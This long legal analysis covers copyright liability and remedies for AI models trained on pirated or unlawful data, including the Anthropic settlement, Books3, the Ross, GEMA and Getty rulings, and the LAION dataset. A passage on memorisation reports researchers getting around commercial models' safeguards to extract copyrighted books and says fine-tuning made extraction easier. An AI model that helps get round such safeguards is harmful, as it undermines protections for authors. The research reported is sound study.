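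- **Scanning.** This was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with a single digital copy.
- **Keeping a pirated library.** This was not fair use. Anthropic meant to keep the books indefinitely, including books it might never train on. Buying a copy later would not undo the piracy, though it might reduce the damages.

On this reasoning, the model is not the product of unlawful training, even if some of the text came from pirated files. A court that follows Alsup can order the developer to pay damages for the pirated copies in its library and to delete them, but it has no grounds to order a remedy against the model.

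The restitution cases support a less lenient result. An embezzler cannot keep the profit by arguing that they could have made the same investment with honest money. By the same logic, the fact that Anthropic could have bought the books, as it later did, should not settle how much it gained by pirating them. Alsup did not have to address this, because he had ruled that the training itself was lawful.

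Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a lawsuit over its Llama models, although Meta had also downloaded pirated books. He treated the downloading as part of the training and excused both, because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. Alsup, by contrast, had doubted that a company could ever justify downloading pirated copies of books it could have bought. This disagreement matters a great deal to companies that downloaded a ready-made training dataset and never kept a general library.

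### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup let the copyright owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi sue as a class, and Anthropic settled in August 2025, before a trial on damages. His successor in the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each before costs.

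That is four times the usual minimum of $750 that a court can award per infringed work without proof of loss. The maximum, for wilful infringement, is $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for this many books. By April, publishers and authors had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that puts the payment at $3,127 for each claimed book after lawyers' fees and other costs. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split the payment equally with their publishers.

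Under the agreement, Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated books it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, except for files it must preserve as evidence. This exception could delay the destruction, since about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to change or delete any model. At least one objector asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the remedies available under the settlement. She did not decide whether a court could have ordered deletion after a trial. A judge can approve or reject a class settlement but cannot add terms to it.

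She also cited Anthropic's representation that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any commercially released model. This seems to contradict press reports, including Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), which says that Anthropic used pirated copies of the authors' works to train Claude. Alsup's ruling had also described Anthropic selecting books from its library for training. Both accounts could be true if the models trained on these copies were never commercially released. However, the representation does not cover Books3 and was never tested at trial.

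If the representation is correct, none of the commercial models learned from the files at issue, so deleting Claude would have been a strange remedy for this class. If it is wrong, the authors gave up their main claim over the training in exchange for money. The settlement releases Anthropic from claims over its past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. Authors keep their claims over the models' outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of books not on the list keep all their claims. Authors Alliance, a non-profit group that promotes wide access to authors' work, observes in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement.

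Appeals have left the payment date uncertain. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August 2026, and a class member whose objections had failed appealed at the end of that month. The release takes effect only once the courts have resolved any appeals or the time to appeal has run out. According to Writer Beware, the novelist Courtney Milan speculated that the class member's appeal, if refiled properly and on time, could delay payments, perhaps substantially.

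The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw a model or notify its API customers, who are in D's position in the invented supply chain. It also gave those customers little protection. If a business publishes a passage that Claude has copied from one of the listed books, the author can still sue, because the release does not cover outputs.

### Books3 and the datasets made from it

The settlement left out Books3, which had already spread well beyond Anthropic. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, assembled it in 2020 from a pirate site called Bibliotik. He wanted small research groups to have the kind of book data he believed large companies were using.

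EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, put Books3 into The Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text that it published at the end of 2020. In 2023 the company Together and its partners included Books3 in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. Books accounted for about 26 billion of RedPajama's 1.2 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 percent, and some of those tokens came from books that are out of copyright.

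Cerebras, a chip company, then removed duplicates and very short documents from RedPajama to make SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Most of what Cerebras removed was repetitive web text, so the share of books rose to about 4 percent. The cleaning had nothing to do with copyright, though a developer could easily mistake it for a check on the data's legality.

Presser's copy went offline in August 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group. The site that hosted RedPajama also blocked access to the dataset's book files. Neither step affected developers who had already downloaded the data, and they received no notice.

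Authors have since sued several of those developers. Three lawsuits filed in California in late 2025 follow Books3 along different routes.

| Defendant | Filed | Model | How Books3 got there, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | September 2025 | OpenELM, a family of small open-weight models | Through RedPajama |
| Salesforce, a business software company | October 2025 | XGen, a family of language models | Through The Pile and RedPajama |
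| Adobe, which makes Photoshop | December 2025 | SlimLM, small models for working with documents on phones | Through SlimPajama, made from RedPajama |

All three began as proposed class actions. The authors' allegations about the data are fairly easy to support, since Apple and Adobe had named RedPajama and SlimPajama in their published descriptions of the models. Fair use is the harder issue. The defendants can cite Chhabria's ruling and argue that they downloaded the data only to train on it, while the authors can cite Alsup's doubts about pirated sources.

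This also discourages developers from disclosing their training sources, because a published list gives authors the evidence they need instead of leaving them to guess what "publicly available text" includes. Ring's settlement with the FTC created a similar incentive.

### Why each firm answers for its own copy

The authors can sue everyone in the supply chain, from Presser to Together to Cerebras to Adobe, for their own copying, so they do not need to argue that liability passes from one to the next. American copyright law gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and anyone who downloads a dataset reproduces every book in it. When Adobe downloaded SlimPajama, it made its own copies, and it would be liable for them even if Presser, Together and Cerebras no longer existed.

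The authors also don't have to show that Adobe knew about the piracy, because ignorance is not a defence to infringement. It can lower the damages to as little as $200 per work if the company had no reason to suspect a problem. Copyright is therefore much harsher on Adobe than restitution is on an innocent recipient, who owes at most what they received. Adobe is also more exposed than Clarifai was, because an author's right applies to everyone who copies the book, whether or not they promised the author anything.

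In the invented chain, the same rule would apply to B if the diaries were published books. It would not obviously apply to C, the fine-tuner, which downloads weights and never receives the dataset. Apple published OpenELM's weights, so there are real companies in C's position. An author suing one of them for copying would have to argue that the weights contain a copy of the book, which is disputed. D sends requests to a hosted model and has even less to do with the copying. C and D could still be liable for outputs that reproduce protected text.

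### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The most important American ruling on copying through an intermediary concerns a much smaller model. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, hoping to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross first tried to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused (Levi, Feirman and colleagues, 2025, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*).

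Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos to train Ross's model, with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case. The opinions are in the public domain, but Thomson Reuters' editors wrote the headnotes.

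Judge Stephanos Bibas had at first wanted a jury to decide most of the case. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He also rejected Ross's claim to be an innocent infringer, as the law firm FKKS notes. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use.

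Two parts of the decision bear on derived data. The first is how Bibas arrived at the figure of 2,243 headnotes. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the questions in the memos. Bibas compared each headnote with the memo question and the original opinion, and counted only those where the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. A memo did not infringe merely because its writer had been looking at Westlaw. This test is stricter than the "derived in whole or in part" wording of the FTC's orders, under which all 25,000 memos might have counted.

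Second, Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. It would probably have lost that argument, since it had commissioned the memos for its own product. But because Ross conceded, the court did not decide when a developer is responsible for copying in a dataset that someone else made. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, regards this as a warning for any company that outsources its data work.

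Ross argued that its use was fair because it used the headnotes only in training and customers never saw them. The judges thought this made little difference, because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. They called the use "minimally transformative, at best", and found that Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had. Ross also pointed out that it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this didn't help because each headnote counts as a separate work.

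Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote that accurately states a rule of law leaves its writer little choice of wording. The judges stressed that Ross's system did not generate text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

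The appeal did not involve a remedy. The judges had agreed to answer questions about originality and fair use before the case was over, and Bibas had granted only partial judgment. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that he left other headnotes and Westlaw's classification system for trial. Ross closed its search engine in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, years before any court found that it had done wrong, so an order to destroy the model would now affect no customers.

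Unlike in *Bartz*, the training itself was unlawful here. If a later court applied the same reasoning to a large model that competes with the works it was trained on, the argument for deletion would be much stronger than it was against Anthropic.

### When a court can order a model destroyed

Claimants who want a model deleted cite section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act. It allows a court, in a final judgment, to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that could be used to reproduce those copies.

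Section 503(b) plainly covers a training dataset full of pirated books. It could cover a model on either of two arguments. The model might itself be a copy, if its weights contain the work, or it might resemble a printing plate, because someone can use it to reproduce the work. The second argument requires evidence that the model can produce the text, so memorisation would matter under both. A model that learned from a book but cannot reproduce any of it would be hard to fit into the statute, even if the developer got the book unlawfully. In this respect, section 503(b) is narrower than the FTC's remedy.

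Judges also have a choice, since the section says "may". The congressional committee that explained the provision in 1976 wanted courts to be able to dispose of infringing articles without needless waste. A judge could therefore let a developer keep using a model for a year while it trains a replacement, or require filters that stop the model from reproducing the work. This discretion leaves room for the kind of proportionality test that Wilf-Townsend proposes.

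When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the companies to destroy all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable, made a similar request when it sued OpenAI in April 2025. Claimants often ask for every remedy a statute offers, so these requests are weak evidence of what the publishers expect to win. But they strengthen the publishers' position in settlement talks, because a company facing even a small risk of losing its main product has a reason to pay more.

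If a judge granted the Times' request, the burden would fall on many businesses that had no part in the copying. Every company whose software sends requests to an affected GPT model would be in D's position. The judge would therefore have a strong reason to consider these customers before choosing a remedy, although they would not be parties to the case.

### Indemnities and licensing deals

API customers have mostly dealt with this risk by contract. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced in late 2023 that they would indemnify business customers against certain copyright claims. Under such an indemnity, if an author sues D over an answer that A's model produced, A pays for D's lawyers and any damages or settlement.

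These promises generally exclude customers who switched off the safety filters, changed the output or set out to copy a protected work. Google's promise expressly covers claims about its own use of training data as well as claims about what its models generate.

An indemnity pays for claims against the customer but does not keep the model running. If a court ordered A to destroy its weights, D might have no claim under the indemnity, because nobody would have sued D. D would have to rely on other terms in its contract, which usually let the provider withdraw a model and limit what the provider owes for the disruption. A customer that wants protection against deletion needs a promise of notice and a replacement, and preferably a second supplier.

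Firms that download open weights are usually worse off. Meta licenses its Llama models without any warranty and requires users to indemnify it against claims arising from their own use. C therefore carries the legal risk even though it knows the least about the training data of anyone in the supply chain.

Private deals can also take a model out of service without a court ruling. The three largest record companies sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written descriptions, in June 2024 for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. As part of the Warner deal, Suno said it would launch licensed models in 2026 and then deprecate its current ones. Udio and Universal announced a new service trained on licensed music, with the old one available in a restricted form until the new one launches.

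These agreements came closer to the claimants' ideal than the Anthropic settlement did, because the companies agreed to replace models trained on the disputed recordings. But deprecating a model means the company stops offering it. Suno did not say that it would destroy the old models' weights or develop the new models without using the old ones.

The deals could affect every user because Suno and Udio run their models on their own servers. This also meant that the deals could hurt users immediately. Udio stopped letting people download the songs they had made, then reopened downloads for 48 hours after complaints. Those users had paid for a service and had not copied anyone's recordings, and no judge had ruled on whether Udio had broken the law.

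## Does a model contain copies of its training data? GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI

Whether an author can sue C, the fine-tuner in the hypothetical supply chain, depends on what is in the weights C downloaded. If they contain a copy of a book, C copied the book by downloading them and copies it again whenever it backs up the model or passes it on. The author could sue C for that copying alone, without arguing that A's wrongdoing taints every model derived from A's data.

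In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model contains copies of its training data, and they seemed to disagree. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI, were not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. A Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. Much of the difference comes from the evidence, because GEMA, the claimant in Munich, could show the models outputting the lyrics, while Getty had nothing similar for its photographs.

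### Nine songs

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany on behalf of songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics, including those of Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data but denied that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of them.

GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a particular song were, without web search, so the answers could not have come from a website. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), Munich's first regional court (LG München I) found the lyrics clearly recognisable in the answers, though the wording was not always exact. It held that comparing such answers with a text known to have been in the training data is enough to prove memorisation, provided that the questions are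 simple and the text is long enough. Whole song lyrics are too long and complex to reappear by chance.

OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how easily a user can do this, it wrote a riddle with 13 clues whose solutions together formed lines from "Atemlos" and another of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI had given the chatbot the lines almost word by word, whereas GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title. In some tests the lawyers had told the chatbot that it was an expert on lyrics, but that did not give it any of the words.

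The judges then had to decide whether a memorised text is legally a copy. German courts define a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with the help of a device. OpenAI argued that no identifiable part of a model holds a song, because the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The judges considered this irrelevant. An MP3 file discards part of the sound and some JPEG files scatter a picture's information around the file, yet both are copies. Because the model could reproduce the lyrics in recognisable form, the judges did not need to settle how memorisation works.

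The European Data Protection Board uses a similar but less strict test for personal data, asking whether anyone is reasonably likely to extract it from the model. The Munich judges held that a copy exists even if retrieving it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. A developer might therefore convince a privacy regulator that its model is anonymous and still lose a copyright case over the same weights.

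OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns. The judges accepted that it covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a training dataset, because those serve only the analysis, but in their view it does not cover a copy that stays in the weights after training. OpenAI had said that memorisation was unintended, so the judges reasoned that it could hardly claim to have made those copies for analysis. They also held that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. That would put most large language models outside the exception.

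German academics are divided over the ruling. According to lecture slides by Förster (2026), a law professor, Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that a model is not a copy in the technical sense because its weights do not represent any particular work. Peukert's objection is persuasive for a model that can only summarise a song, but much less so for one that returns the lyrics nearly word for word.

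### What OpenAI has to do

The order bars OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its models, as it did in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or in its chatbot's answers, but does not require it to delete a model. Each breach can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and it owes damages. The ban extends to copying that OpenAI gets others to do, but it does not bind a firm that acts on its own account.

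In practice the ban may have nearly the same effect as an order to delete the model. OpenAI cannot remove a single song from the weights, so to stop storing the lyrics it might have to retrain the model or stop running it in Germany, where it has some of its servers. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from the German chatbot in April 2025, so this order, like Korea's against Alipay, came late in the use of at least one model it covered.

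OpenAI asked for six months to adjust, and the judges refused. The company had known about the complaint for a year, since GEMA's warning letter of November 2024, and had said that training a new model takes about six months. OpenAI argued that an immediate ban would harm education and research. The judges replied that the interests of third parties count only indirectly, that other companies offer similar models, and that OpenAI had not shown that an immediate ban would cause it any particular hardship.

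German copyright law has stronger remedies, including destruction and recall of infringing copies, both subject to a proportionality test, but the order contains neither. The law also lets an infringer who acted neither intentionally nor negligently pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, if obeying would cause it disproportionate harm. OpenAI did not qualify because the risk of memorisation had been public since 2021, when researchers, including an employee of OpenAI's parent company, published a study of OpenAI's GPT-2 model.

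### Getty's photographs

Getty alleged that Stability AI had scraped millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over the images the model generated, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The only copyright claim left was for secondary infringement.

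English law uses that term for people who deal in copies that someone else made, so it is the nearest thing in English copyright law to a rule about downstream parties. As Justice Joanna Smith explains in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a business infringes if it imports, possesses or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty's argument had four steps:

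1. The weights of Stable Diffusion are an article.
2. Making them involved copying Getty's photographs onto servers, which nobody disputed.
3. That copying would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had done it in the UK.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, and Stability infringed by offering them for download in the UK.

This argument does not require the weights to contain any photographs, and Getty accepted that they contained none. Getty was in effect using a statute to argue that the model was tainted, meaning unlawful because of how it was made. If Getty had won, a British firm that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion could have been liable for merely possessing the model, once the firm had reason to believe that it had been trained on unlicensed photographs.

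On the first step, Stability mainly argued that an article must be a physical object, but Smith disagreed. The 1988 Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying. Parliament was thinking of floppy disks, but British courts generally read statutes in the light of later technology. Smith therefore held that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an infringing copy, and so an article. This favours copyright owners, because a distributor cannot escape liability just by sending a file over the internet.

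Getty lost on the fourth step. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a judge had held that a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second it held copied data. Smith concluded that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, she described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. The law firm Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* summarises the result as a rule that using infringing copies to create something does not make the new thing an infringing copy.

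Thomas Brox, an expert witness, supported this conclusion by comparing file sizes. One dataset used in training takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion fit into 3.44 gigabytes, about one 64,000th of that size. The weights cannot hold all those images, but they could hold a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures almost identical to images in its training data, mostly images that appeared there many times. Getty had no evidence that this had happened with any photograph it was suing over.

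The English ruling therefore leaves open what would happen if a claimant proved that a model had memorised its photograph. On Smith's reasoning, the weights would then contain a copy, and a firm that imported them could be liable.

### Appeals and a second German ruling

Neither ruling is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, according to the legal directory Chambers. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes her view that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the appeal to address whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether Stable Diffusion contained copies. Getty will find it hard to win the second point because it conceded it at trial. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in autumn 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal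 won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

OpenAI's appeal is before the higher regional court in Munich. On July 31, 2026, the chamber that had ruled against OpenAI also ruled for GEMA against Suno, the American song generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the case concerned six musical works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that Suno admitted training on them. The judges again treated memorisation in the weights as copying.

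The new order goes further in two ways. In LG München I (2026), the judges ordered Suno to stop copying the works for training in the United States, a kind of claim that Getty could not bring in London. They applied American copyright law and decided that fair use did not excuse Suno. Another law firm, Bristows, calls it in *GEMA v Suno* the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. Suno must also stop storing the six works as parameters and stop offering the model in Germany, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If courts uphold a ban on offering a model, copyright owners could seek the same ban against websites that host open weights. But the law firm CMS notes that the judgment is not yet final, and American judges may not share the Munich court's view of American law.

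The EU's Court of Justice could settle part of the dispute. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, and it concerns a chatbot's answers, which can infringe copyright even if the model's weights contain no copy of the work. A ruling from the court would bind judges in Munich but not in London.

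### How much of a book a model remembers

The best evidence on books comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models that anyone can download to see how much of 200 books each had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, and the researchers recovered the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from it almost word for word.

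The first version of the paper used a stricter measure, counting only 50-token passages that a model would reproduce at least half the time. On that measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 percent for a similar-sized model from Meta's first Llama generation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant in the lawsuit that Meta won before Judge Chhabria.

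Commercial models have safeguards that are supposed to prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested four hosted models from 2025, again including the Harry Potter book in their tests. They recovered 95.8 percent of it nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the models. The results also don't show where a developer got the book, since long passages of a famous novel appear all over the web.

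A low score may mean only that the safeguards worked. Later in 2026, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah, Ginsburg and Chakrabarty fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on fiction. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels enabled them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text had almost no such effect. The passages must therefore have been in the weights since the original training, and fine-tuning only made them easier to extract.

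This supports the Munich court's view that a text can be in a model even if the model does not readily produce it. It also undermines the common defence of pointing to output filters, which make infringing answers unlikely but do not change what the weights contain.

Repetition in the training data seems to be the main reason why models memorise some works and not others. The experts in the Getty case thought so, as did research cited by the Munich judges, which also found memorisation mainly in large models. A text may be repeated by accident, because many websites quote it, or on purpose, because the developer trains on the same data several times. Popular songs and bestsellers are therefore much more likely to be memorised than obscure novels.

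Whether a model contains a copy therefore depends on both the work and the model. On this evidence, J. K. Rowling could argue that every company with a copy of Llama 3.1 70B has a copy of her first book, but Kadrey could not argue the same about *Sandman Slim*. Both results might be different for the next version of the model. Claimants would have to test each model for each work. GEMA could do this for nine songs, but it would be much harder for a class of several hundred thousand authors. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their findings do not clearly favour either side in the copyright lawsuits.

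The law also sets no percentage of a book that a model must memorise to contain a copy of it. The Munich order bans reproducing the lyrics "in whole or in part", and the EU's Court of Justice has held that an 11-word extract can be protected if it expresses its author's own creativity. By that standard, many more books than those Llama memorised in full could count as copied, provided the claimant can find the memorised passage.

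### What this means for C, D and E

The diarists own the copyright in what they wrote, so in principle they could use GEMA's argument, but they would struggle to prove that the model memorised their entries. Each entry probably appeared only once in A's dataset, so the model is less likely to have memorised it than a hit song, unless A trained on the diaries many times. Copyright would therefore give the least help to the people whose secrets A misused, and they would do better under data protection law.

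The argument is more dangerous for C if the dataset also included a best-selling medical guide that A had no right to use, and the model memorised it. Under the Munich ruling, C would be storing a copy of the guide on its own servers, and the publisher could sue C without suing A. C could not rely on A's filters. If C was not negligent, it might offer to pay instead of giving up the model. But German courts expect anyone who uses a protected work to check carefully that they have the right to, and after two widely reported judgments C would find it harder to claim that it did not know about memorisation.

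In England, the rule on secondary infringement would protect C until C knew, or had reason to believe, that the weights contained the guide. That protection may not help C much, because C would also have made a new copy by downloading the weights. Making a copy is primary infringement, which does not depend on knowledge.

C's fine-tuning probably would not remove the guide. It is less certain whether fine-tuning would make the guide easier to recover, because the 2026 experiments used novels and synthetic text, which are not much like C's insurance letters. An injunction would also burden C less than it would burden A, because C would have to abandon this version of the weights but could fine-tune another base model on the same letters.

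D, the API customer, does not have the weights, so it has no copy of the guide. English law would not treat D's use of a model on foreign servers as importing the model. D would still lose its product if a court ordered A to stop running the model. A German court might not delay such an order for D's sake, since the Munich judges gave third parties' interests only indirect weight.

It is less clear whether D is liable for the model's answers. The Munich judges held OpenAI, as the operator, responsible for infringing answers to simple questions, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) reads the Suno ruling as making the provider liable, not the user. D is both a user of A's model and a provider to its own customers, and neither ruling dealt with such a company.

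E, the distiller, trained its student model on answers from A's model and never copied A's weights. Showing that A's model contains the guide would therefore not prove that E's does, and a publisher would have to test E's model separately. But E also saved A's answers as training data. If those answers included long passages from the guide, E copied the passages by saving them, just as Adobe copied the books in SlimPajama, and it could be liable for that even if its student model contains none of them.

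## Fine-tuned versions of an open model: Stable Diffusion 1.5

An order against A, the developer in the invented supply chain, does not erase the weights that C has already downloaded. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that the American company Runway released in 2022, is a real example of this problem. It belongs to the family of models that Getty sued over in London. People had been downloading it for more than a year when a researcher showed that the dataset behind it linked to illegal images.

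That dataset was LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from the public web. LAION told Courthouse News, in *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*, that its datasets contain links but no images. Anyone training on LAION-5B therefore had to download the images themselves.

### What Stanford found

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. The search compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material and used classifiers to find new candidates. It found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child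 Sexual Abuse*.

LAION (2024) later checked the dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations, as well as Thiel's list, and found 2,236 matching links, or about one link in 2.6 million. LAION calls this an upper limit because many of the links no longer work, but the limit covers only material that these organisations or Thiel had already identified.

The unlawful share was tiny compared with the diaries, which made up 2 percent of A's training text. Runway can have gained almost nothing from these images, so the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong gives little reason to destroy the model. The better reasons concern the harm the model can do. Thiel was cautious about attributing that harm to the illegal images, because a model can produce abuse imagery by combining things it learned from lawful pictures, but thought they probably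 had some influence, especially where the same image appeared repeatedly.

Thiel recommended that people holding training sets derived from LAION-5B delete or clean them. Thiel also recommended ending distribution, "where feasible", of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no safety measures. The proposal resembles a product recall more than algorithmic disgorgement, since fine-tuned versions with safety measures could stay available.

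*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an IEEE Spectrum article by AI safety experts, goes further. It argues that using such a model harms the children in the training images again, whatever the user asks it to draw, and that platforms should refuse to host it until someone has rebuilt it without those images. On this view, a filter is not enough. Stable Diffusion's standard safety checker examines finished pictures, and anyone running the weights can leave it out. A lasting safeguard would have to change the weights themselves, which is the aim of machine unlearning.

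### Cleaning the dataset

LAION took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links, but the request was not binding. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to stop an open dataset from spreading when no central authority hosts the data.

Dataset recipients had a strong reason to act anyway. Possessing such images is a crime in many countries, regardless of who compiled the links. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. A firm in B's position would therefore have been in legal trouble over its own files, even without any finding against LAION.

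On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It removed the 2,236 suspect links along with tens of millions of other entries, because a list of the suspect links alone would have given people a directory of abuse material. Someone with the old dataset can delete the entries missing from the new one without learning which were illegal. This was much more practical than the letters Rite Aid had to send, which described the biometric information and left recipients to find it.

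### The missing download page

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel called for withdrawing the "tainted models" as the next step. The day before, Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. IEEE Spectrum reports that the model had been the most popular image generator there, with more than 6 million downloads in the previous month.

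Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. The IEEE Spectrum experts believed that their questions had prompted the removal. ABC News reports that the AI researcher David Evan Harris had contacted Runway only days earlier, which supports the experts' view. Neither account mentions an order from a court or regulator.

Hugging Face had the power to remove the model, but told IEEE Spectrum that it had not done so. It had considered removing it once before, when Runway published the model and Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of Stability's intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion thread, the Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page as disputed and reserved the right to disable it, until Stability withdrew its request. Hugging Face kept hosting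 the model for eight months after the Stanford report. Asked why, it pointed to its safety tools and to a version of Stable Diffusion that suppresses inappropriate images.

Civitai, another popular site for image models, kept hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. It told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove the model only on evidence of misuse. By then the Stanford report had been public for eight months, and Thiel had singled out Civitai in an interview that Fortune (2023) published. A company with a duty to inquire could hardly have relied on that answer.

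Nobody had to keep the model off Hugging Face either. In August 2026 the site still had a copy, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* described as a mirror of Runway's deprecated page. Another page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file whose hash, a code calculated from its contents, matches that of Runway's original, so the two files are identical. Developers whose software fetched the model from Runway's page could fix it by changing the address in their code.

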